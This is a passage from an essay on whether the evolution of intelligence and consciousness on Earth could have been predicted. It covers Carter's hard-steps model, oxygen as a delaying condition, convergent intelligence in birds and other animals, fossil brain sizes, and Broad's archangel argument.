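The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times, because a step that took a billion years is unlikely to be one that normally takes a million. But they fit a waiting time of a trillion years as well as one of a billion billion, so the weight given to such long times comes from the prior. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate how much the prior would have to change. With three steps, it would need a maximum waiting time of about 40 billion years to leave a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had a better than one in ten chance of evolving.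 They think that maximum is unreasonably low, since a step might have needed a rare combination of many separate changes. That is a fair reason to take long times seriously, but hardly a reason to give them so much weight. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) used a different statistical approach and found odds of only about 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

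The result also depends on treating our own existence as no evidence about how common observers are. Some philosophers instead accept the self-indication assumption, under which a theory gains credibility in proportion to the number of observers it implies. If two theories were otherwise equally credible, but one implied ten civilisations and the other ten billion, the second would be a billion times more likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that this assumption would reverse their conclusion and make intelligence probable. They object that it would also nearly guarantee an enormous or infinite universe without any astronomical evidence. That makes the assumption hard to accept, but philosophers still disagree about it.

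*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes newly reported Australian microfossils that may be complex cells hundreds of millions of years older than any known before. But in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' model, even if complex cells had appeared three billion years ago, the average waiting time for them could still be over a trillion years. Evidence of a second, independent origin would matter far more than older fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude multicellular life from their list because it appears to have evolved more than 40 times.

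### Events that look unique

All five candidates that Mills and colleagues list seem to have happened only once. Biologists often treat uniqueness as a sign of improbability, but Mills and colleagues give several other ways an event can come to look unique.

Evidence of other cases may have vanished. Plants and algae photosynthesise with chloroplasts, which descend from a bacterium that an early complex cell took in more than a billion years ago. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium separately, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Until biologists discovered this, they had long thought that such an acquisition had happened only once. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised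 it as a second case.

The first lineage to succeed may also prevent others from following. For example, established photosynthetic bacteria can outcompete a newcomer whose chemistry still works badly. A success may also destroy the conditions that allowed it. Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, but photosynthesis later added oxygen, so life could hardly begin in the same way today. Our ancestors may have driven similar species to extinction. Many components of human intelligence also occur in other animals.

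These possibilities make uniqueness weak evidence that a step was hard, but they don't show that any of the five steps was easy. No one has found living descendants of a second origin of life or of complex cells. If there was a second origin and its descendants died out without a trace, the record would look the same as if it had never happened.

### Waiting for oxygen

If the steps were easy, something else must explain why humans took so long to evolve. Mills and colleagues propose that each step became possible only once the Earth was suitable for it, and oxygen is their main example. The air held almost no oxygen for about the first half of the Earth's history. For a long time afterwards it probably held between 1 and 10 per cent of today's level, though some estimates are lower. Oxygen settled near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

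| Step | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level |
|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1–1% |
| Long-term human settlement | 53–59% |
| Fire in the open air | about 88% |

The figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. By this measure, people could have lived on Earth reliably only during the last 9 per cent of its history. This would be the reason for delay that Carter could not think of. His calculation would also change. If we count from 400 million years ago and a billion years remain, the time elapsed divided by the time left is 0.4, and the date of our arrival would not require any hard steps.

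Oxygen levels explain some dates better than others. They fit the late appearance of humans well, although oxygen was high enough for 400 million years before humans appeared. Estimates conflict for animals. Some put oxygen above the minimum animals need hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils, and others put it near or below that minimum until about the time animals arose. Mills and colleagues also point out that suitable conditions only remove an obstacle. Such conditions don't explain how an animal or a brain evolved.

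Carter had already raised the most important objection to the proposal in 2007. Photosynthetic organisms produced the oxygen, so it wasn't an external condition like the brightness of the Sun. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself a hard step, the rise in oxygen depended on the same luck. Mills and colleagues answer that the step may have been easy, and that in some models oxygen would then reach modern levels given enough time. They accept that a geological version of the hard-steps model would still hold if a planet's oxygen was unlikely to rise in time.

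Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a similar idea by making their last two steps impossible until oxygen was high and land vertebrates existed. With that constraint, the dates favoured faster rates, but there was still a more than 60 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in 10¹². This doesn't settle the dispute, because the analysis used the same prior, which allowed very long waiting times. Mills and colleagues claim to have a testable alternative to Carter's model, not a refutation of it.

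### Hanson and the Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson, who has defended the hard-steps model since the 1990s, replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He sorts the events leading to intelligence into four kinds. Some waited for a condition to change, and some for a process of roughly fixed length to finish. Others required life to find a rare solution by repeated trial and error, as in Carter's model. The rest depended on something the planet had only one chance to get right, which might include its initial chemical composition.

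Hanson grants that any one of the known steps might have waited for the right conditions, but he thinks the whole pattern would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. The gaps between the steps are roughly equal, and they are similar to the time the Earth has left. The equal gaps are weak evidence, for the reasons already given, but their similarity to the time left is a better point. The selection effect can explain why the Earth's oxygen did not arrive too late for observers, but not why it didn't arrive much earlier. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may have built up slowly on Earth and could build up faster on other planets. If so, we would expect more observers to find themselves on the faster planets.

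His other objection is that the universe looks empty. Hanson coined the name "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that a lifeless planet will lead to a civilisation visible across space. He estimates that such civilisations arise about once per million galaxies. If every step up to humans was easy, the improbable part must lie ahead of us, perhaps because civilisations usually destroy themselves or because expansion through space is impossible. Mills and colleagues reply that searches for alien technology have covered little of the sky, and that most people who conduct them don't find the silence puzzling. This reply is good for faint radio signals but weaker for civilisations that would have transformed whole galaxies. An empty sky also can't show whether the difficulty lies before humans or after them.

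Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, look for a reason why particular steps would be hard, focusing on the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. Genes specify the machinery that reads genes, so neither is much use without the other. Prokopenko and colleagues see a similar circularity in language, and use game theory to argue that few evolutionary paths lead through such a stage. They offer this as a conjecture. If they are right about the genetic code, a step can be very hard even though it happened early, which nobody would suspect from the formula for average spacing.

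### Combining luck and delay

Watson accepts that evolution had to wait for the planet, but thinks that luck mattered too. He estimates that about half a billion years passed between the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise of oxygen, and at least a billion between the first complex cells and the changes that made way for large animals. In his model, no hard step can happen during these delays. If they add up to Δ, the last of *n* steps happens on average at

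(*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1)

This changes Carter's formula, so that the best-fitting number of steps is the time elapsed minus the delays, divided by the time left. With 4.5 billion years elapsed, 1 billion left and 1.5 billion of delay, that number falls from 4.5 to 3. Watson uses slightly different dates and gets between two and three. One of these steps is the arrival of humans, so he suggests that the only earlier hard steps were oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells.

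Carter's original version of the formula has no delay, Watson's has a delay of about 1.5 billion years, and a delay of about 4 billion years would leave no need for hard steps before humans. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the time humans took to evolve was due to unsuitable conditions rather than to the steps being unlikely.

Better models of the early Earth can help measure this. Donoghue and colleagues report a model by Horne and colleagues in which oxygen takes longer to build up if oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolves earlier. If that is right, the date when oxygen rose depended less on when the bacteria that produced it evolved, and more on the planet, than one would think. This favours a long delay, but it doesn't show that those bacteria were likely to evolve.

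### Observations that could decide

The most useful evidence would come from other planets, because astronomers can study a planet whether or not anyone evolved there. It would not need correcting for the bias that affects evidence from Earth's history.

Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, if there were no hard steps. Watson predicts that astronomers may find planets with simple microbes, but almost certainly none with air like the Earth's after oxygen rose. Since oxygen can also form without life, he recommends looking for methane alongside it. The two gases react, so a planet that keeps plenty of both must be constantly replacing them. A convincing discovery of both gases would be strong evidence that oxygen-producing photosynthesis is not a hard step, but it would not show whether complex cells or intelligence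 are hard steps.

Red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars, offer another test of Carter's model. A typical one lasts about a trillion years, far longer than the Sun. If observers need several hard steps, the extra time should make them more likely to evolve there, by a factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Since we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that something makes red-dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. If climate models showed that such planets are well suited to life, that would cast serious doubt on Carter's model.

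Hanson and three co-authors suggest in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the universe, so any species that finds it empty must have evolved early. This could rescue the model, but it makes the red-dwarf test less decisive.

Life on Mars with a separate origin would show that life starts easily. Martian life related to ours would be harder to interpret, because rocks could have carried microbes from one planet to the other. Fossils of complex cells that formed from a separate merger of microbes would remove one of the strongest candidates for a hard step. If chemists found an easy route to accurate copying in the laboratory, that would count against the prediction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that Eigen's paradox may have no solution without an exceptionally rare event.

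### A forecast from two billion years ago

Two billion years ago, Earth's record would have shown an observer well over a billion years of microbes and one large rise in oxygen. Projecting from this record alone, the observer would have predicted more microbes, and would have been right for a very long time.

Suppose the observer also knows Carter's model, and that three hard steps (complex cells, animals and human-like intelligence) remain, with three billion habitable years left. If each step takes 30 billion years on average, the chance of completing all three in time is (3/30)³/3!, or about one in 6,000. The observer should therefore forecast that no minds like ours will appear, which would be correct on nearly every planet of this kind but wrong on Earth. If all three steps do happen in time, they should come on average 750 million years apart, which puts them 1.25 billion years ago,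 500 million years ago and 250 million years from now. The real dates are within a few hundred million years of these, but the model allows such wide variation that much larger errors would not have been surprising. Using Watson's version of the model, the observer could also predict that large animals would not appear until at least a billion years after complex cells.

If Mills and colleagues are right, prediction would have been easier, but not by extending trends alone. Oxygen had recently risen sharply, so an observer might have expected it to keep rising, but it stayed far below today's level for more than a billion years. There were also no animals yet from which to learn that animals need oxygen. A forecaster who understood the chemistry of rocks, air and living cells could have estimated when the air would contain enough oxygen for large, active bodies. That estimate would have given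 an earliest date for animals like us, and perhaps good reason to expect that something would use the oxygen. It would not have shown that any of those animals would evolve a large brain.

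## Clever animals in separate lineages

By seventy million years ago, animals had had brains for hundreds of millions of years. Someone looking for trends then would have seen dinosaurs of many sizes on land, along with birds and mostly small mammals. They could not have foreseen from the record that about four million years later an asteroid would wipe out all the dinosaurs except some of the birds. Predicting that one particular species would become intelligent was therefore likely to fail, but a forecast that some animals would become much better at solving problems had a better chance because it could come true in several ways.

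Biologists can estimate how many evolutionary paths led to intelligence by looking for convergence, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages. If intelligence arose repeatedly, an observer could have expected it without knowing about primates, but if it arose only among the ancestors of humans, it may have depended on accidents in that lineage.

### Crows, whales and octopuses

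Birds provide some of the best evidence that intelligence evolved in separate lineages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and cockatoos open booby-trapped rubbish bins. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that eight hand-raised ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most tests in a set designed for apes. Yet the last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago.

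Chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds, but this is one specialised skill, not an ability to reach goals in many environments. A cockatoo opening a bin is stronger evidence of intelligence, because its ancestors never encountered bins.

The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much what a chimpanzee does with 400 grams. This is partly because birds' neurons are small and tightly packed. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* mentions a survey in which birds with more neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, were more innovative.

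*The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues, 2022) compared neuron counts from 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same weight. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million, half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than 5 grams. When the team mapped the counts onto the family tree, they found only four major increases in more than 300 million years. One came with the first birds and one with the first mammals. The others came in monkeys and apes, and in a large group of land birds that includes songbirds, parrots, owls and hawks.

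These results support convergence, because birds and mammals gained their extra neurons separately. But they also suggest that big increases are rare. Crows and parrots share two of the four big increases, so they aren't fully independent examples. However, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes one pathway that parrots enlarged and other birds did not.

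Kverková and colleagues suggest that warm blood made the increases possible. Neurons use energy even when an animal is resting, which is a serious burden for a reptile that survives by using very little. A warm-blooded animal already uses so much energy that extra neurons increase its total by a smaller share, and they may make up for the energy they use by helping the animal find food. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its body temperature, fits this idea because its forebrain has about as few neurons for its size as a reptile's. An observer 70 million years ago who understood this could have looked for future problem solvers among birds and mammals, and perhaps among other warm-blooded dinosaurs.

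Whales and octopuses complicate that forecast. The common ancestor of dolphins and humans lived about 85 million years ago and had a small brain, and both lineages later evolved large ones. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, has about 37 billion neurons in the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice as many as in humans. But no whale has built anything comparable to human technology, so a large number of neurons isn't enough to produce it.

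Octopuses are the most independent example of animal intelligence, since their last common ancestor with us lived about 600 million years ago. They have escaped from tanks, unscrewed jar lids and carried shells to use as shields. An octopus has roughly half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms. Its intelligence is not fully independent of ours, though, because the common ancestor probably already had neurons.

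### How birds and mammals build their circuits

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether birds and mammals inherited their circuits for thinking from a common ancestor. The mammalian neocortex has six layers. Birds instead have clusters of neurons, including a large structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge, and for the first half of the twentieth century anatomists took this as a sign that birds acted mostly by reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in birds' brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later studied embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium.

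Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. They studied a circuit in which one group of neurons receives signals from the senses through a relay called the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The team injected embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed cells and later checked where the marked neurons had ended up.

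The neurons that receive signals form first in the chick's ridge, but after other neurons in the mouse neocortex. One stem cell in a mouse can produce every kind of neuron in the circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two stem cells in different places. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits most likely evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop differently.

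In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, a preprint of one of the *Science* papers, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) recorded which genes were active in about 92,000 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared the cells with those of mice and lizards. Inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, were mostly of the same types in all three. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, matched in the hippocampus but differed widely elsewhere. One exception was a group of bird neurons that resembled those in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

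The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found the same resemblance by using deep learning to compare enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that help control when genes are active.

The argument from development assumes that animals which inherit a circuit also inherit the way of building it. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues state this assumption openly and have evidence that it holds for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. But development can change while the finished organ stays much the same, and they accept that their method can't rule out a common origin. Zaremba and colleagues also found that bird neurons from different parts of the embryo can become alike as they mature, so where a neuron starts is an imperfect guide to what it becomes. Experts still disagree about the result. Maria Tosches, who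 studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

The studies are good evidence that birds and mammals separately evolved similar circuits of excitatory neurons, using many parts that both had inherited. They are less direct evidence about intelligence. Chickens, mice and geckos all have versions of the circuit but aren't known as great problem solvers, so having it does not make an animal especially clever. The neuron counts are more important for this question because birds and mammals each acquired most of their neurons later, even if their common ancestor already had the circuit.

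### What fossils show about brain size

Neurons don't fossilise, so palaeontologists measure the space inside the skull instead. Large animals tend to have large brains, which means that brain size has to be compared with body size. The American psychologist Harry Jerison did this with the encephalization quotient, or EQ:

EQ = *E*/(0.12 × *P*^(2/3))

Here *E* is the weight of the brain and *P* the weight of the body, both in grams. The denominator is the brain weight Jerison expected for an average living mammal of that body weight, so an EQ of 1 is average. He chose the power 2/3 because he thought of the brain as mapping the body's surface, which grows more slowly than its weight. An animal eight times as heavy as another should therefore have a brain four times as heavy. A 65-kilogram person should have a brain of about 194 grams. The actual weight is about 1,350 grams, which gives an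 EQ of 7.

Jerison, Early and colleagues (2025), in *Digitized endocasts and brains*, give measurements for more than a hundred fossils, including these:

| Animal | Age | Brain | Body | EQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyracotherium*, an early relative of horses | 53 million years | 24 g | 11 kg | 0.41 |
| *Merychippus*, a later horse | 15.5 million years | 259 g | 110 kg | 0.94 |
| *Equus occidentalis*, an ice-age horse | 30,000 years | 869 g | 550 kg | 1.08 |
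| *Paramylodon*, a ground sloth | 30,000 years | 502 g | 1,100 kg | 0.39 |
| *Australopithecus africanus*, an early relative of humans | 3.5 million years | 440 g | 40 kg | 3.13 |

In this sample, horses' brains grew much faster than expected from their body size. But the ground sloth lived more than 50 million years after *Hyracotherium* and had a slightly lower EQ. Jerison and colleagues also measured how much of the brain's outer surface was neocortex. Over the past 60 million years, the average in mammals has risen from about 20 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the maximum today is around 80 per cent, in primates.

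These averages are rough. Jerison died while the paper was under review, and his co-authors warn that they don't know how he treated incomplete casts. The analysis also doesn't adjust for how closely the species are related, so one change shared by several related species can be counted more than once.

The rise was not steady either. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues reported that mammals' relative brain size fell for about ten million years after the asteroid, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. An observer who measured the trend soon after the extinction would have got its long-term direction wrong. By contrast, the astronomer Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations in 1960, argued that mass extinctions may speed up the growth of intelligence because cleverer animals survive them better.

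EQ is also an imperfect measure of intelligence. It can rise because a lineage's bodies have shrunk, and Kverková and colleagues point out that brains of equal size can contain very different numbers of neurons. Even in hindsight, specialists disagree about how many neurons dinosaurs had. In 2023 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had about as many forebrain neurons as a baboon, and others replied with much lower figures. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a paper in that dispute, adds that body size accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals. A high count in such a heavy animal might therefore be poor evidence that it was clever.

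### Russell's dinosauroid

The Canadian palaeontologist Dale Russell had studied a small meat-eating dinosaur, then called *Stenonychosaurus*, which had large eyes, grasping hands and an unusually big brain for a dinosaur. He noted that the largest relative brain sizes had risen over geological time, and in 1982 he asked what might have happened if this dinosaur's lineage had survived and followed the same trend to the present. He proposed the "dinosauroid", an upright, tailless creature with three-fingered hands and a brain about as big as a human's, and Ron Séguin made a life-sized model of it. Someone observing the trend 70 million years ago might have made almost exactly the same forecast.

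Russell offered the dinosauroid as a thought experiment, but it shows how forecasting from a trend can go wrong. The record for relative brain size can rise even if most lineages hardly change, because different lineages can set it in turn. Gould made a similar argument about complexity in general. A rising record is therefore little reason to expect larger relative brain size in any particular lineage. Russell also chose the dinosaur because its brain was already exceptional, but that doesn't mean its descendants' brains would have kept growing faster than those of other lineages.

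The humanlike body was even more speculative, because a trend in brain size gives no information about posture, tails or fingers. Russell thought a heavy head would be easier to balance on an upright body, but critics have found the result suspiciously human.

Birds provide a partial check on Russell's prediction, since they are close relatives of *Stenonychosaurus* and have had 66 million years to evolve since its lineage died out. Some became excellent problem solvers, but none has a brain nearly as big as a human's or looks like the dinosauroid. Flight limits how heavy a bird's head can be, but ostriches and the extinct moas lost the ability to fly and evolved large bodies without large brains. Russell would have been right that dinosaurs would become cleverer, but wrong about almost everything else he predicted.

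### Conway Morris and Sagan on why intelligence was likely

The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris studied the Burgess Shale fossils that inspired Gould's thought experiment about replaying life, but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he argued that something like human intelligence was close to inevitable once life had begun. Such intelligence might still be rare in the universe, because life itself might rarely begin.

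He argues from physics that only a few designs work well for a given task, so lineages that face the same task tend to end up with similar ones. For example, similar eyes evolved in octopuses and vertebrates, sabre-toothed predators among both placental mammals and relatives of the marsupials, and powered flight in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. If tool use, social learning and large brains have also evolved repeatedly, then the ingredients of human intelligence were available in several lineages, and another group could have combined them if primates had died out.

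In a 1995 debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr, the astronomer Carl Sagan said he was looking for "functional equivalents" of humans, which could build and operate radio telescopes but didn't have to resemble us. Each route to such a creature might be unlikely, he said, but there might be so many routes that one of them would probably succeed. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) quotes much of their exchange.

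If a planet has 1,000 lineages of animals, each with a 1 in 500 chance of ever producing radio telescopes, the chance that all of them fail is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14 per cent. The planet therefore has about an 86 per cent chance of radio telescopes, even though any particular lineage will almost certainly fail. But if each lineage's chance is 1 in 100,000, the planet's chance is only about 1 per cent. Sagan therefore needed evidence about the size of each lineage's chance, and he offered a general trend towards larger brains and the principle that "it is better to be smart than to be stupid".

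Conway Morris had many more examples, and the evidence about birds has grown since he wrote. But a list of convergences leaves out the traits that evolved only once, so its length doesn't show how often evolution repeats itself. His argument also depends on the right traits occurring together in one animal, which could be the unlikely part. An octopus can solve puzzles and has arms that grip, but it usually lives only a year or two and doesn't raise its young, so it has little chance to pass on what it learns.

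### Simpson, Mayr and Lineweaver on why it was not

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued in 1964 that nobody should expect to find humanoids elsewhere, because any species results from a long series of particular events and no extinct species has ever evolved again. This is a good argument against expecting another *Homo sapiens*, but it doesn't apply to Sagan's definition, which depends only on what a creature can do.

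Mayr attacked Sagan's principle. If being smart were generally better, he argued, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, and they haven't. Among more than 28 major groups of animals, he found intelligence in only one, the group that includes vertebrates, with octopuses and their relatives as a doubtful second case. Within the vertebrates' group, he found high intelligence only in a small subset of primates. Sagan replied that bacteria had become smart, since humans descend from single-celled life. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver rightly sides with Mayr on this point. The bacteria that did not give rise to animals have also been evolving for some three billion years, and none has evolved a brain.

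Mayr's count shows that intelligence doesn't benefit every kind of organism. An oak can't move, for example, so a brain would use energy without helping it. But his count doesn't refute Sagan's claim about whole planets, since intelligence has to evolve in only one lineage for a planet to have it.

Lineweaver also criticised the fossil trend. Elephants have the longest noses of any living animal. If someone traced their ancestry and measured the noses, the graph would show them lengthening into trunks, but nobody would conclude that evolution tends towards long noses. Humans chose to measure relative brain size because theirs is so large, and he argued that their ancestry produces a rising graph for the same reason the elephants' does. Relative brain size stayed roughly level in most of the lineages that split off from the human one.

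Birds, dolphins, and the group that includes carnivores and hoofed mammals are exceptions on Jerison's graph. Lineweaver argues that they aren't independent of us, because all animals shared more than three billion years of evolution before they diverged. Dolphins and humans inherited heads, small brains and the same genes for adjusting them, so it isn't surprising that brains sometimes grew larger in both lineages, but creatures on another planet would have inherited none of these.

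That is a strong objection to using dolphins as evidence about aliens, but it matters much less for a forecast about the Earth. An observer 70 million years ago would have known that heads, neurons and brains already existed, and this shared inheritance would have made further large brains easier to predict than they would have been for an observer of the first cells, before any of these had evolved.

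Lineweaver also suggests treating separate continents as independent trials. He argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, several continents should have produced their own examples of it, but they did not. Australia, New Zealand, Madagascar and South America each spent tens of millions of years cut off from most other land. Their clever animals include cockatoos in Australia, the kea (a mountain parrot) in New Zealand, and capuchin monkeys in South America, some of which crack nuts with stones. But none of these places had a species with advanced technology until humans arrived.

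This is a better test than most in the dispute because it includes failures, but it is small. If each of the four places had an even chance of producing such a species in the time available, all four would fail one time in 16, compared with one time in 10,000 if each had a 90 per cent chance. It is therefore hard to believe that human-like intelligence was nearly certain to evolve in any given place within a few tens of millions of years, though it could still have been fairly likely, or have evolved later. The trials also weren't fully independent, since the ancestors of the capuchins arrived by sea from Africa.

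### Problem solving and technology

Much of the disagreement comes from how specific the forecast is. Conway Morris can cite several lineages that solve new problems, while Mayr and Lineweaver can reply that only one has built a telescope. Both facts are consistent with animals often becoming clever but rarely developing advanced technology.

The further step is cumulative technology, in which each generation inherits tools and methods and improves them, until people use things that no one could have invented alone. Chimpanzees and crows use tools, but nothing they make has gone through a comparable series of improvements. Neanderthals and our other extinct relatives made complex tools too, but they belonged to the same lineage as us, so they don't count as a separate origin.

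An observer 70 million years ago could therefore have reasonably predicted that some animals would become much better at flexible problem solving. Birds and mammals had already made two of the four big increases in neurons, and flexible behaviour is obviously useful to an animal that moves about in a changing world. The observer could not have predicted that these animals would include crows and apes, and had little basis for predicting when they would appear. Cumulative technology would have been much harder to foresee, because no animal had taken even the early steps towards it.

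Lineweaver objects that Sagan's "functional equivalents of humans" are a category with only one known member on Earth, so it makes no sense to expect aliens to fill it. He calls his evidence indirect and grants that he may be misreading it. But a category can have one member for a long time and then gain others. Around 250 million years ago, insects were the only animals that had ever evolved powered flight. An observer at the time who followed Lineweaver's reasoning would have concluded that flight was peculiar to insects, yet pterosaurs soon evolved it too, followed later by birds and bats. The elephant's trunk, however, may remain unique. The fact that humans are the only known example therefore doesn't show whether their equivalents are likely to evolve elsewhere.

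The count is even less informative for technology, because people could only ask the question on a planet where technology had already arisen. If the first technological species prevents a second, as Mills and colleagues suggest it might, there would be only one example today no matter how easy the step was.

The date of that success is slightly more useful. Suppose that animals about as clever as apes and dolphins first appeared 50 million years ago and could exist for another billion years. If the step from them to technology is hard but happens in time, Carter's model makes every date in those 1,050 million years about equally likely, so the chance of it happening in the first 50 million is about 5 per cent. If the step is easy, we should expect an early date. The early arrival of humans is therefore some evidence that the last step was not extremely hard, even if the steps leading to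 clever animals were. But the calculation depends on when animals first became clever enough. Nobody knows how clever the octopus's relatives were 300 million years ago, and if some animals were clever enough by then, the 5 per cent becomes 23 per cent.

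## Consciousness: what a perfect calculator could not deduce

An observer of the early Earth who correctly predicted every clever animal, including the crows that use tools, would still not have settled whether any of them would feel anything. Intelligence depends on what an animal does, so an ideal calculator that can work out every movement can work out intelligence too. But even a complete list of movements doesn't include experiences, and several scientists and philosophers have concluded that no amount of information would let the calculator deduce them.

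### Du Bois-Reymond's limit

Emil du Bois-Reymond, a German physiologist known for his work on electricity in nerves, gave a famous lecture on the limits of science in 1872. According to *Emil du Bois-Reymond and the tradition of German physiological science* (2014), he delivered it in Leipzig to a congress of German scientists and physicians. In *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, du Bois-Reymond imagined that Laplace's ideal calculator knew the position and motion of every atom in a brain as exactly as astronomers know those of the planets. He argued that it would still find only moving matter, and that nothing about the motions would show why they come with the scent of a rose or the pain of a toothache.

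He thought this gap opened when some very simple creature first felt pleasure or pain, and that human thought added nothing equally mysterious. In 1880 he gave another lecture, on seven riddles of the world, and applied the motto "ignoramus et ignorabimus" (we do not know and will not know) to three of them: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He also listed the origin of life and the origin of thought and language, but he believed science could in principle explain life, and could explain thought once sensation existed. His view implies that an observer of the early Earth might have predicted that cells would form, but could not have predicted that any creature would feel pleasure or pain.

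The Munich botanist Carl Nägeli objected to the standard behind this verdict. As the socialist philosopher Joseph Dietzgen reported in 1878, Nägeli took du Bois-Reymond to teach that knowing a natural phenomenon means reducing it to the mechanics of simple, indivisible atoms, and that there is no real knowledge because no such atoms exist. Nägeli argued that this makes all scientific knowledge impossible instead of showing where its limits lie. His objection is fair to what du Bois-Reymond said of matter, but it has less force for sensation, because du Bois-Reymond argued that consciousness would stay unexplained even if the mechanics of atoms explained everything else.

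### Broad's archangel

The English philosopher C. D. Broad reached a similar conclusion by an argument that is easier to check. During the First World War he had worked in a chemical laboratory for the Ministry of Munitions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, and many of his examples come from chemistry. Broad (1925), in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, argued roughly as follows:

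1. To predict what a whole will do, one has to know how its parts behave separately and also how their behaviour combines. Two taps that each deliver ten litres a minute may deliver less than twenty together, because they share a pipe.
2. Sometimes people have learned the rule for combining from other things. A man who has never seen a clock can predict what one will do if he knows how its maker put it together and has studied springs and wheels elsewhere.
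3. A property is emergent if no such prediction is possible, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own and in other combinations.
4. Silver chloride seems to have emergent properties. As far as anyone knew in 1925, studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would not reveal them, so a chemist had to examine a sample.
5. That may be mere ignorance. If all atoms consist of the same charged particles obeying the same laws, a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms as easily as we see haystacks could deduce the whole of chemistry without any samples.
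6. Even this archangel could not deduce the smell of ammonia. It could work out that each molecule has three hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, that the gas dissolves readily in water, and that it causes certain changes in the nose and its nerves. It could not know that a smell comes with those changes unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia itself.
7. So the laws that connect matter with smells are emergent, whatever physicists discover about matter.

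Broad did not mean that emergent properties are random. The same smell might accompany the same changes in the nerves every time, but the archangel still could not foresee it before the first case.

His reason for step 6 is that we can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its speed and direction, but we can't arrive at sky-blue by thinking about colour in general without having seen it. Alexander had already denied that an ideal calculator could predict new qualities, but he applied this to life as well. Broad's archangel is a better test because it distinguishes between properties that might follow from better physics and those that apparently would not.

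### What survived quantum mechanics

In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bind. Chemists can now work out the shape of an ammonia molecule, a low pyramid with nitrogen at the top, from the charges and masses of its particles. Silver chloride therefore no longer supports the claim that chemistry contains emergent laws.

Later work also undermined Broad's suggestion that the power to reproduce might be an emergent property of living bodies, one that nobody could deduce from their chemistry. Von Neumann's imaginary machine showed how reproduction can follow from an arrangement of ordinary parts, and DNA turned out to play the same role in cells as the machine's tape of instructions.

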